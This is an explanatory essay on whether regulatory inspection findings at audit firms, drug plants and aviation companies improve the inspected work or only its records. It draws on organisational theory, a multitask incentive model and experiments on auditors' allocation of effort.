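# How regulatory inspection findings change the work they are meant to improve

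## What an inspection finding is and what happens after it

In a regulatory inspection, a public authority examines whether a company's work meets the rules that govern it. An inspection finding is an inspector's written statement that specific work or conditions fall short of a rule or standard. The company usually responds with a corrective action, which is whatever it does or promises to do about the finding. The regulator closes the finding when it accepts that action as sufficient. Audit firms, drug plants, airlines and aircraft makers in the United States have worked under such arrangements for years, and outside reviewers have recently begun to examine AI companies in similar ways. Regulators hope that findings lead to better audits, drugs and aircraft, but a company can also satisfy an inspector by producing better records of the same work. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the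 work improved or only the records did.

### One finding, two answers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes the audit of a consumer business called Issuer C. The company had to check whether its long-lived assets and leases were still worth the amounts in its accounts, so it forecast the cash that each group of assets would bring in. For one group, the forecast relied on an assumed rate of revenue growth. If that rate was too high, the accounts might overstate what the assets were worth. According to the inspectors, the auditors did not evaluate whether the company had a reasonable basis for the rate, or whether it could carry out the plans behind it.

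The firm's written reply is confidential, so the public cannot know what the audit team did next. The team could test the estimate again by comparing the assumed growth with past sales, asking whether management has the money and staff for its plans, and recalculating the value at a lower growth rate, then press the company for a write-down if the old figure no longer holds. Or it could leave the old test alone, write a memo explaining why the test was adequate, and add a checklist item requiring future teams to confirm they have considered growth rates.

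Retesting the estimate concerns substance, which here means the quality of the work itself, judged by results such as correct audit opinions, sound drugs or safe aircraft. The memo and the checklist are documentation work, which means writing, reviewing and filing records that show work was done. Someone who tested nothing could draft the memo from the file, working in the firm's quality department or in a shared service centre, a separate office, often abroad, that performs standard audit tasks for many teams. Low-context staff are people who produce or check records of work they neither did nor know well.

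A record can be part of good work. Writing down the reasons for accepting a growth rate may show that one of them is weak, and a reviewer can catch an error only if the reasoning is on paper. A checklist may prompt a test that a hurried team would have skipped. In a drug plant, investigators use the record of a failed batch to work out which other batches may have problems. The memo may be an honest and complete answer if the team tested the growth rate but didn't write it down. A record is useful if it changes what somebody does or would let somebody else discover that the work was wrong.

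### Audit firms: the PCAOB

According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025), the board's staff inspected more than 230 firms in 2024 and reviewed more than 900 audits. Firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies face an inspection every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors pick the audits without the firm's input, mostly by estimated risk, a method called risk-based selection. Of the 64 PricewaterhouseCoopers audits in the 2025 inspection, inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A team with a list of special topics, including work that the firm had sent to offshore shared service centres, chose the other four. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, so the results do not represent the firm's work as a whole.

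The PCAOB's 2026 procedures describe the next steps. Inspectors read the work papers (the files in which auditors record their tests and conclusions) and interview the audit team. If something looks deficient, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they are still concerned, they describe the problem in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the inspection report. A firm has 30 days to challenge findings in the draft, and it can later ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, to review the final version, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains.

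Part I.A of the report lists the most serious findings about individual audits. A Part I.A deficiency is a finding that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Six of the 64 audits had such deficiencies, including Issuer C's. Part I.B lists less serious breaches of the standards, such as inaccurate forms, and Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients.

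A Part I.A deficiency concerns the audit as it stood at signing, so later work cannot erase it. The published report may therefore look the same whether the team retests the estimate or only writes a memo. The PCAOB's procedures also include no public step for closing a single deficiency of this kind. Inspectors may check a sample of the firm's repairs, and a firm that neglects to make them risks disciplinary action or criticism of its quality controls.

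Part II of the report contains criticism of the firm's quality controls, which are its firm-wide policies on matters such as training, supervision and internal review. This criticism goes through a formal closing process. Part II stays private at first, and the firm has 12 months from the date of the report to submit evidence that it has dealt with the criticism. The director of inspections makes a recommendation, and the Board decides. If the Board is not satisfied, it publishes the criticism, as it did in September 2026 with further portions of two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The standard is fairly forgiving. A firm must show substantial progress in good faith, but according to DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff issues Spotlight on public accounting firm quality control remediation* (2023), it need not "completely and permanently cure" the problem.

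The process is also slow. PCAOB staff gave an example in slides prepared for discussion. Inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts in mid-2025, the report is dated March 2026, and the firm has until March 2027 to respond. The Board has historically made its decision between four months and three years after that deadline, so a decision on a weakness in audits of 2024 accounts could come as late as 2030.

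*Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a PCAOB staff discussion draft that the Board has not endorsed, reviews the outcomes for 34 firms. Firms whose remediation the Board judged satisfactory had introduced new mandatory templates, checklists and work papers, or training with attendance near 100% and a test at the end. Some had hired experienced reviewers, moved work away from overloaded partners or begun checking audits before signing. Firms failed when they repeated old training, made cosmetic changes to existing tools or asserted that they were already careful. For criticisms about estimates, the staff's example of a good response is a new set of work papers covering every type of estimate, and their example of a bad one is a work paper covering only one type.

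So the Board's staff want more than a memo, and some of what they reward, such as a lighter workload for partners, clearly affects the audit work. But under the same analysis, later inspection results can corroborate a decision without settling it. Well-designed and well-documented actions can outweigh bad later results, while good later results cannot make up for badly designed actions. This rule can be defended on the grounds that later inspections cover different audits, in small numbers, and a firm may have been lucky. But it also means the Board can close a criticism because the firm's actions are well designed and documented, even while the audits themselves still look poor.

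The PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* warns that at some firms the people who write the plan may have had no part in the inspection and may not understand the criticism. It advises them, in effect, to call the PCAOB and then look for the root cause. Staff also mark down plans that leave auditors' behaviour unchanged and monitoring that counts only activity.

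These procedures are changing. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC's final approval in November. PCAOB staff have also proposed examining a firm's quality-control system first and replacing Parts I.A to I.C with a severity scale. If the Board adopts the proposal, inspectors will rely more on a firm's account of its own controls, though the law still requires them to review individual audits.

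### Drug plants: the FDA

Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit a drug plant and compare what they find with current good manufacturing practice, the federal rules on how companies must make, test and store drugs. Under US law a drug counts as adulterated if its maker's methods break those rules, so an investigator can object to a badly cleaned machine without showing that any tablet is impure.

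At the end of the visit, the investigator leaves a Form 483, which lists the problems observed. It records the investigator's judgement, not a final agency decision, and need not be complete. In draft guidance published in March, FDA (2026) described how a firm should respond. Replying is voluntary, but the agency plans to review in detail any reply it receives within 15 business days before deciding on further action. It will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to review a later reply.

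Three weeks is a short time to prepare the file FDA would like to see, which includes a risk assessment of drugs already on the market, an investigation report with root causes, a plan of corrective and preventive action, and a way of checking whether the plan works. Firms may send a plan and a timetable first and the rest later. The reply should name whoever prepared it, who may be a consultant or a lawyer, and FDA recommends hiring a consultant when the observations concern data integrity. People who know little about the work may therefore end up writing the reply. FDA tries to limit this risk by asking for the signature of an executive who controls resources, and by recommending interviews with employees whose jobs relate to the problem.

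Much of the guidance concerns the work itself. In FDA's example, staff cleaned a machine improperly, and interviews show that they use the same poor procedure on other machines. FDA says the firm should extend its investigation to all of that equipment and every drug made on it. Rewriting the cleaning instructions for only the first machine would answer the observation but leave most of the problem in place. FDA also wants firms to check whether their corrections work, using more than routine sampling and testing.

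The agency then puts the inspection in one of three classes: no action indicated (NAI), voluntary action indicated (VAI) or official action indicated (OAI). Slides from an Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance workshop (2023) refer to the letter announcing the class as the 90-day notification letter. Under VAI, the agency leaves the corrections to the firm. OAI can lead to a warning letter, which is a formal, public notice of significant violations, and beyond that to seizures or court orders. FDA can follow a warning letter with a close-out letter once it is satisfied with the corrections. For lesser observations, investigators may not check whether the firm kept its promises until the next inspection.

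### Airlines and aircraft makers: the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies less on a single visit and more on surveillance, a continuing programme in which its inspectors check airlines' records, procedures, training, aircraft and crews. Events such as rapid growth, a merger, financial distress or complaints from employees can prompt a closer evaluation.

A growing part of this surveillance concerns the airline's safety management system, the company's own arrangements for finding hazards, assessing their risk, controlling them and checking whether the controls work. FAA inspectors first assess whether the system is well designed and then whether it works in practice. *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025) reproduces some of the questions inspectors answer. These include whether the airline has documents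 showing that the people who assess risks are competent, and whether an inspector can trace each hazard through the records to an analysis, a control and an acceptance by someone with authority. Inspectors answer yes, no or not applicable, with codes for problems such as skipped steps and workarounds. The reproduced questions set no threshold for how well a system must work, so an airline could get a yes for a risk assessment that is complete but wrong.

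Another branch of the FAA audits manufacturers' quality systems, which cover how a company controls design data, suppliers, production and parts that fail inspection. How often it audits a company depends on risk. A manufacturer with several product models, high output and many outside suppliers falls into the top risk tier.

When an inspector finds a breach, the regulator often tries to correct it before resorting to punishment. In *Order 8000.373C* (2022), the FAA takes the view that root cause analysis and training best correct deviations that arise from flawed procedures, simple mistakes or lack of understanding. It handles many of these through a "compliance action", which FAA's *N 8900.323* defines as a step below administrative or legal enforcement. According to Aviation Week's *Checklist*, the inspector establishes what happened and who was involved, then carries out a root cause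 analysis. The FAA also generally forgoes enforcement when it accepts a company's prompt disclosure of its own violation. The agency reasons that people hide errors from an inspector who punishes them. However, a company may then face little pressure beyond the inspector's persistence.

The FAA does not have the staff to examine every design and test, so it authorises private individuals and organisations to make some approvals on its behalf. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, those people can be employees of the manufacturer. Such an engineer may avoid the low-context problem by knowing the aircraft far better than any government inspector, but is paid by the company whose work is under review.

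### What inspectors see, and who closes the finding

PCAOB inspectors see the least of the work because they arrive after the audit is over. They can see the information the auditor kept and what the client has published, but they don't have access to the client's managers or books. Interviews help, but inspectors still have trouble telling whether an undocumented test was ever done. Reviewers of AI safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) can be in a similar position.

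An FDA investigator can watch a machine run, open a cupboard and question an operator, and so has a better chance of noticing that the records don't match the work. But most of a plant's output was made when no investigator was there, and for that output the investigator also depends on batch records. FAA inspectors can look at aircraft and crews too, but the more they focus on the management system, the more they judge a company's description of how it handles risk.

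Who can close a finding varies. The Board decides on a Part II criticism, following its staff's recommendation. At FDA, officials decide whether a reply is good enough, and the agency acknowledges that the written reply may be the main item they review. An FAA compliance action stays largely with the inspector and the local office, though an employee with delegated authority may settle a question about a design. All of them rely on evidence that the company supplies, and they usually have to decide before anyone can know whether audits, drugs or flights have improved. This arrangement is reasonable, because waiting for proof of improvement would leave findings open for years, but it gives companies a strong reason to invest in evidence that a regulator can read quickly.

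### Outcome measures and their weaknesses

To find out whether substance has improved, researchers need outcome measures. These are counts of real-world results, such as restatements, recalls, shortages and accidents, that do not simply reflect an inspector's opinion. The share of audits with Part I.A deficiencies is not an outcome measure, because a laxer inspector would lower it too. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog raised that suspicion when the rate at the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Compliance scores have a related fault. The International Civil Aviation Organization rates national regulators by the percentage of satisfactory answers to as many as 790 questions, and Gilbert and colleagues judged that this measures compliance more than effectiveness.

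A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. It is good evidence that an audit missed something, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the audit was sound, since a careless auditor may have an honest client with correct accounts. Inspections also lead to restatements. One PricewaterhouseCoopers client restated its accounts in connection with the 2024 inspection, so closer scrutiny can raise the number of restatements even as audits improve. Some errors are never counted as restatements. In the 2025 inspection, Issuer F found a mistake in a required disclosure in connection with the inspectors' review and adjusted it in a later filing, without announcing that investors should stop relying on the earlier statements.

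Recalls have the same ambiguity. FDA lists a recall among the steps a firm might take after a Form 483, so a conscientious plant may recall more than a negligent one. A recall also requires someone to detect the defect, and a patient whose tablet contains too little of the drug will seldom know.

Drug shortages are easier to observe, but they are a poor measure of drug quality. A plant may stop production because its drugs are unsafe or because it is replacing the equipment that made them unsafe, and supply can also fail when demand jumps or a product becomes unprofitable. Shortages are more useful for measuring how much a corrective action harms patients.

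The public cares most about accidents, but airline accidents are so rare that a company can neglect maintenance for years without having one. A crash also has many causes, and the inspected work may be only a small part of them. Safety specialists call accidents a lagging indicator because counting them measures only harm that has already happened. Regulators therefore also track leading indicators, such as the number of trainees per instructor, which they can monitor before anything goes wrong. Gilbert and colleagues note that the international guidance relies on belief to link such indicators to future accidents.

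## Theories of why findings improve work or only add records

The usual argument for inspection is deterrence. A firm that expects inspectors to catch and punish poor work has a reason to do the work properly beforehand. Suppose an audit team could save $20,000 of staff time by skipping a test. If inspectors pick one audit in twenty and would notice the gap half the time, the chance of discovery is 2.5%, so skipping the test pays unless discovery would cost the team more than $800,000. That cost could be a fine, a lost client or a partner's lost bonus.

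Deterrence can affect work that no inspector reviews, because the team doesn't know which audits inspectors will choose. It is weaker when the team can guess. Under risk-based selection, a large, troubled client is more likely to be chosen than a small, quiet one, so a calculating firm would take more care with the large one. Deterrence also depends on what inspectors can notice. If a well-written memo cut the chance of noticing the skipped test to one in ten, the cost of discovery would have to exceed $4 million to deter the team.

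A firm can also learn from a finding. Managers at a drug plant may believe that their cleaning procedure works, and an investigator who has watched the same procedure fail elsewhere can correct them. This can work without a penalty if the firm wants to make clean drugs. The benefit should be greatest at inexperienced firms, spread to every machine that staff clean the same way, and last as long as the people who learned the lesson stay.

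Other lapses come from habit. Staff know they should calibrate a scale every morning, but nothing happens when they skip it, and after a few months hardly anyone does it. An inspection reminds them, or gives a quality manager grounds to insist. This improvement would come quickly and then fade, and some statistical studies of drug and device plants test for such decay between inspections.

### Why records can grow while the work stays the same

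Sociologists have long doubted that an organisation's official procedures describe what its employees do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished day-to-day work from formal structure, the blueprint of departments, positions, programmes and written policies. They argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because laws, courts, professions and public opinion expect it, whether or not it improves the work. In one of their examples, which is close to inspection, employers need safety rules, safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rules.

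General rules fit particular jobs badly, and an organisation that enforced them strictly would keep exposing its own inconsistencies. So it lets its practice differ from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers hand the work to professionals, who settle the details informally. Goals become vague, and data on results are no longer visible. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so the organisation tries to minimise it and make whatever inspection remains ceremonial. In Meyer and Rowan's view, outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials and categories at face value too, because doing so is more stable than looking closely.

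On this account, a finding about growth-rate assumptions would produce a new policy and a new form, but the auditors would keep testing growth rates as before. But decoupling shields the work from bad rules as well as good ones, and Meyer and Rowan thought that committed employees often keep things running smoothly behind the scenes. They took no position on whether such organisations are effective overall. They illustrated their argument with examples, many from schools and hospitals, but did not measure the effects of any inspection.

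They also did not expect all organisations to be equally decoupled. Customers and governments can examine each car that a manufacturer sells, and a court can condemn it, but nobody can discredit a high-school graduate so easily. Applied to inspected industries, this argument implies that decoupling should be worst in auditing, where outsiders can seldom tell a sound opinion from one that was right by luck. It should be milder in drug plants and aircraft factories, where a laboratory can test a tablet and an inspector can measure a part.

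In *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that when auditors cannot examine an organisation's work directly, they examine its systems of control. At a hospital, for example, they might ask whether there is a procedure for reviewing surgeons' results and whether someone signed the reviews, without looking at any surgery. To be auditable, the organisation then has to produce the targets, sign-offs and files that such a check requires. Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that use formal structure to keep inspectors away from the work, whereas Power's inspectors ask for that structure. The FAA does something similar when its inspectors trace a hazard through an airline's records, and so would the PCAOB if it adopted its staff's proposal to start with a firm's quality-control system.

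In The Independent on the day the pamphlet came out, Power accepted that demanding audits are often necessary to prevent fraud and waste. He complained that a narrow form of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, disputed his wider diagnosis. Checking controls also has a practical defence. An inspector who finds that a tablet plant's alarm for bad batches is disconnected learns something about every batch, while retesting a single batch gives information only about that one. The method fails when the inspector can't tell whether a control works or has only been described well.

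In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) drew a related distinction for workplace safety. Safety work is activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, induction courses and audits. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argued that evidence of safety work stands in for prevention because prevention is extremely hard to measure. But they thought organisations might still need safety work that prevents no injuries, because a company couldn't operate without convincing its stakeholders that it was doing enough for safety.

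Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds: physical work changes the workplace, social work affirms the value of safety, administrative work maintains rules and requirements, and demonstrative work proves safety to outsiders. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile blog post, objects that this division builds in its creators' assumptions about what safety is and leaves out the ethical work of helping people tackle risk. The categories are still useful for describing how staff spend their time. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals concentrated on social, administrative and demonstrative work, and found physical safety work organisationally difficult.

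Provan and Rae (2020) set out the chain of causes on which much regulation relies in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors. A regulator's demands lead a company to demonstrate its safety, which keeps a safety management system going. The system changes procedures or equipment, and the job becomes safer. Any of these steps can fail. For example, many Australian crews do a "Take 5", a short pause to look for hazards before starting a job. If the company requires a form, Provan and Rae said, the apprentice may fill it in alone in the truck while the others set up, and then pass it round for initials.

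The apprentice's form may do little harm, but Provan and Rae also described supervisors who once spent the whole day with their crews and now spend half of it preparing paperwork for the next day. In their view, an inspector's demand for proof of safety helps if producing the proof helps the company manage the risk, and does harm if it takes people away from managing it. They made an exception for proven controls such as harnesses at height and supports in deep trenches. Their account of the supervisors is an anecdote from fieldwork, and the more flexible style of safety management they favour also has little controlled evidence behind it. Still, they pointed out that records take time away from the work, which Meyer and Rowan's theory mostly leaves out.

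### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem using an employer whose worker has several tasks, some harder to measure than others. One of their examples is a teacher who should teach both basic skills, which a standardised test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Paying the teacher for test scores may make her work harder, but it also steers her attention towards what the test covers.

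In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort beyond a certain point is costly to her. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, which partly depends on luck. If the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the worker does more of it. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement, so the bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

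The sign of C₁₂ matters most for inspection. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, so doing one makes the other easier, and the employer should offer a bigger bonus. If it is positive, they are substitutes, and a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. Suppose that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. The numerator of the formula is then 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the employer would do best to discourage the measured task, even though it has some value and even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

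Holmstrom and Milgrom took the argument further with the example of a builder who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and the job is worthless without care. If the builder can devote his attention equally well to either, any bonus for finishing on time will draw all his attention away from care. The homeowner does best to pay a flat fee and rely on however much work the builder will do willingly. This result depends on the extreme assumption that the two uses of attention are perfectly interchangeable, and a regulator could hardly respond by dropping every penalty for an incomplete file.

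An employer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do better when they give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An audit firm following this advice might move recording to separate staff to protect its auditors' time for testing, but those staff would know less about the work they were recording.

### An auditor with 100 hours

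An example with invented numbers shows how the same penalty can help or harm. An auditor has 100 hours to split between testing and recording. The file should contain 25 entries, one for each planned test. Each test takes three hours, and the auditor faces a penalty for every missing entry.

Left to herself, she would test for 60 hours and spend 40 on the file. More testing means chasing the client for documents, which she dislikes, and less would make her uneasy about signing the opinion. If she moves hours from one task to the other, her discomfort in points is the square of the hours moved, divided by ten. She chooses the split with the lowest total of discomfort and penalties.

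Suppose each entry lists the results of a test, such as the invoices she traced to bank statements and the amounts she found. She cannot honestly write the entry without doing the test, and writing it takes an hour. In her 60 hours of testing, she can do enough tests for 20 entries, which leaves five gaps. Writing the 20 entries takes only 20 of her 40 recording hours, and she spends the rest indexing and tidying the file. To fill a gap, she has to take three hours from indexing or tidying and do another test.

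With a penalty of 3 points per gap, she gets 15 penalty points if she changes nothing. If she fills one gap, she gets 12 penalty points and 0.9 points of discomfort, for a total of 12.9. The total is 12.6 for two gaps (9 plus 3.6) and 14.1 for three. She therefore fills two gaps, and her testing rises to 66 hours. At 10 points per gap, she fills all five and tests for 75 hours.

Suppose instead that each entry is a memo explaining why the evidence was sufficient. A memo takes two hours to write whether or not anyone did the test, because most of the wording comes from last year's memo. Her 40 recording hours produce 20 memos and again leave five gaps, but now she can fill each gap by taking two hours from testing. At 3 points per gap, filling four gaps causes 6.4 points of discomfort and the remaining gap adds 3, for a total of 9.4. The total would be 9.6 if she filled three gaps and 10 if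 she filled all five, so she fills four and tests for 52 hours. At 10 points per gap, she fills all five and tests for only 50 hours.

| Penalty per gap | Testing hours if the entry requires the test | Gaps left | Testing hours if she can write the entry without it | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| 3 | 66 | 3 | 52 | 1 |
| 10 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

At the highest penalty both files are complete, so an inspector who counted gaps would rate them equally, even though one contains 25 tests and the other 16 and part of a seventeenth. At the middle penalty the file with less testing looks better, because memos are quicker to produce than tests. A rapid fall in findings is therefore weak evidence of better work.

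In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the tasks interact through the worker's own costs. In the example, they interact through the way she produces a record, which their general model also allows. The example also fixes the total at 100 hours, but a firm could pay for ten more, enough to fill every gap in the second file without cutting any tests. Clients might then pay higher fees for audits of the same quality. The example also leaves out any tests that writing a memo might prompt.

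Most files contain both kinds of entry. A laboratory instrument's printout is hard to obtain without running a sample, but a capable writer can produce a plausible root cause analysis after a few phone calls. People can cheat even on a measure closely tied to the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

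### Predictions that evidence can check

Both sides expect findings to fall after an inspection, so researchers have to look at something else to tell them apart.

| What researchers can observe | If substance improves | If only records grow |
|---|---|---|
| Later findings | Fall | Fall |
| Outcomes in inspected work | Improve | Stay flat |
| Outcomes in work not inspected | Improve, perhaps by less | Stay flat |
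| Where extra effort goes | Into the work, including parts that inspectors rarely see | Into files and whatever inspectors are likely to choose |

Outcomes could also get worse if recording takes time from the work, as it did for the auditor writing memos. The damage should be greatest where budgets are fixed and staff can write the record without doing the task. If a firm moves its best people to the work inspectors tend to select for inspection, the damage may appear first in work that inspectors rarely select. Experiments on shifted effort can test that behaviour directly.

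Work that nobody inspected is especially useful for telling the theories apart, because almost any theory allows a firm to repair the particular audit or machine that an inspector criticised. If findings deter poor work, other audits should improve too, most of all those whose teams think an inspection is likely. If the firm learned something, the improvement should spread to work that uses the same procedure. For example, a lesson about cleaning one machine should improve the cleaning of similar machines but not the packaging line. If findings renew attention, work should improve quickly, but the improvement should fade until the next visit.

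A finding that staff can answer only by running a test or replacing equipment should improve outcomes more than one they can answer with a memo. If Meyer and Rowan are right about products that outsiders can judge, the gap between the drop in findings and the improvement in outcomes should be wider in auditing than in drug manufacturing.

Outcomes that do not change after inspections are difficult to interpret, because restatements and accidents are imperfect measures and a small study may miss a real improvement. Improvement can also be misleading, because inspectors tend to visit firms that have just had a bad year, and many of those firms would have had a better one next anyway. Researchers therefore need to compare inspected firms or audits with similar ones that were not inspected, ideally because the regulator chose at random. Even then, they may find both better work and added paperwork,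 since a single finding can lead one audit team to run a test it had neglected and lead the head office to send every other team a new form.

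## Experiments on how people respond to inspection

Researchers can choose at random who is inspected, which separates the effect of an inspection from a recovery that would have happened anyway. In laboratory experiments, students and working auditors have made decisions about invented companies. These experiments show how people divide their effort, but not whether any real audit got better. Researchers have also studied real workplaces and factories chosen for inspection by lottery, where they could track injuries and pollution.

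### Two clients and six units of effort

In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar built a small audit market on computers to test what happens when inspectors focus on risky clients. She recruited 105 undergraduates at a large state university and used a 2 × 2 design, in which some students faced inspections and others did not, and every student handled both a lower-risk and a higher-risk client. They played for about an hour and earned $5 to $31 in cash, with an average of $19.55. Bhaskar excluded nine who had misunderstood the penalty for a wrong report, so her main results cover 47 students with inspections and 49 without.

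The instructions avoided the language of auditing and called the students "verifiers". Each student checked the values of two assets in each of 20 periods. One asset had a 20% chance of a low value and the other a 40% chance. A low value represented a serious misstatement in a client's accounts. Students had to spend at least one unit of effort on each client, could spend no more than six in total, and kept the money for any units left over. More effort made a misstatement more likely to trigger a warning. On the higher-risk client, the chance of missing a misstatement fell from 40% at the lowest effort to 12% at the highest.

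The student then issued a report. Students lost 500 points for reporting a problem, which represented the trouble of disagreeing with a client. They lost nothing for a clean report unless the accounts were wrong and the error was discovered, when they lost 6,000. Half of errors were discovered. Warnings were right 90% of the time, so ignoring one carried an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000, or 2,700 points. Bhaskar therefore counted any clean report after a warning as a low-quality decision.

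Students in the inspection group had a 50% chance of an inspection in each period. The reviewer picked the higher-risk client 95% of the time, so that client had a 47.5% chance of being inspected and the other had a 2.5% chance. An inspected student lost 150 points, plus a penalty of up to 150 more for low effort. Students also knew that the experimenter would read out everyone's penalties to the group at the end, largest first. Bhaskar set the amounts so that, with or without inspections, the most profitable choice was to put three units of effort into each client and follow the signal when reporting. A student who cared only about money therefore had no reason to behave differently in the two groups.

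| Average, before statistical adjustment | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on lower-risk client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Effort on higher-risk client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Warnings ignored, lower-risk client | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Warnings ignored, higher-risk client | 10.3% | 6.0% |

Effort on the higher-risk client rose by almost a third, while effort on the lower-risk client fell slightly, a drop that could be due to chance. In the two-task model, a penalty on one task can reduce effort on the other, but these students mostly paid for the extra effort with money they would otherwise have kept.

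The inspected students' judgement about the lower-risk client suffered. After Bhaskar adjusted for the period and the semester, they ignored 15.1% of warnings about that client, compared with 7.3% among the other students. This difference is only suggestive, because its p-value of 0.064 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. There is stronger evidence that the inspected students treated the two clients differently, since they ignored only 9.1% of warnings about the higher-risk client (p = 0.013). In an earlier version of the experiment with 44 participants, the share of ignored warnings about the lower-risk client rose much more, from 2.4% to 19.3%. But warnings in that version were always right, so students who ignored one were knowingly filing a false report, and some may have gambled on not being caught.

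Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety, drawing on attentional control theory, which holds that worry fixes people's attention on the threat and leaves less for everything else. After the last period, students rated how much pressure they had felt over each client and how relaxed or nervous they had been. Those who felt more pressure over the higher-risk client tended to be more nervous, and more nervous students ignored more warnings about the lower-risk client. In the inspection group, nervous students were also more likely to describe a strategy other than following the signal for the lower-risk client.

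The evidence on anxiety is weaker than the result on effort. Average nervousness did not differ significantly between the two groups. Bhaskar measured it with a single question at the end of the game, when students who had lost money through bad decisions had good reason to feel nervous. The pattern held after she controlled for earnings and bankruptcies, which partly addresses this concern, but she could not assign anxiety at random as she did inspections.

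She also ran a study with 42 participants, identical to the 44-person version except that students could spend seven units of effort instead of six. With the extra unit, inspections no longer raised effort more for the higher-risk client than for the lower-risk one, and decisions about the lower-risk client no longer got worse. The harm may therefore occur only when resources are scarce, as in the busy season, when audit teams have tight budgets and deadlines. But with so few participants, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. If scarcity does matter, a firm that responds to inspections by hiring people may avoid the harm that would come from asking more of the same team.

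Bhaskar's reviewer could see exactly how much effort a student had made, so no student could avoid a penalty by writing a better account of skipped work. The experiment is therefore evidence about how inspections shift effort and attention, but not about how many people would choose paperwork over the work itself if they could.

### Hours moved between accounts

Students in a game may not behave like auditors. Detzen, Gold and Wright's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned how many hours to spend on each account in an audit. The researchers told some of them that the risk of inspection was high for trade receivables (money that customers owe the client) and told the others that it was low. The risk of a misstatement in receivables was the same for both groups.

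Auditors who thought an inspection likely planned to spend about seven more hours on receivables. They found the time by cutting hours elsewhere, including on accounts with a high risk of misstatement. Under auditing standards, they should instead put their effort where a misstatement is most likely. As the two-task model would predict, these auditors shifted effort, whereas Bhaskar's students largely added it.

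The experiment held the risk of misstatement constant, so the extra hours cannot be justified by arguing that inspectors focus on receivables because audits often go wrong there. In practice, inspectors using risk-based selection try to choose the areas most likely to contain errors, so extra hours will often go where they are needed. Hours are misdirected when the inspector's idea of risk differs from the real risk, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens. It also measured plans for an invented client, and a real team might restore the missing hours once a test found something unusual.

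Many practicing auditors try to guess which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect. Bhaskar mentions a more extreme case in which several leaders and partners at one of the four largest firms illicitly obtained confidential information about planned inspections, which led to criminal prosecutions.

### Whether random selection would help

In its summary of the 182-auditor study, the American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, because auditors may neglect work that they expect nobody to inspect. Bhaskar also thinks that a random element might help, but she warns that it could make matters worse, because auditors who think an inspection is likely and feel unable to manage the risk may become more anxious and make poorer decisions.

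The disagreement depends on why the neglected work suffers. If auditors move hours away from it because they can guess where inspectors will look, random selection removes their reason to do so. If the work suffers because worry impairs their judgement, random selection may add to the worry. Both explanations could be true, in which case random selection might lead auditors to distribute their hours better but make worse decisions.

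Suppose the reviewer in Bhaskar's game chose between the two clients by tossing a coin, with the same 50% chance of an inspection in each period. Each client would then have a 25% chance of being inspected, which is ten times the original chance for the lower-risk client but little more than half the original chance for the higher-risk client. Students might take more care with the lower-risk client and less with the higher-risk one, which would do more harm than good if most misstatements are in the riskier accounts. However, neither client would be less likely to be inspected than the other, and Bhaskar found harm only for the client that was less likely to be inspected.

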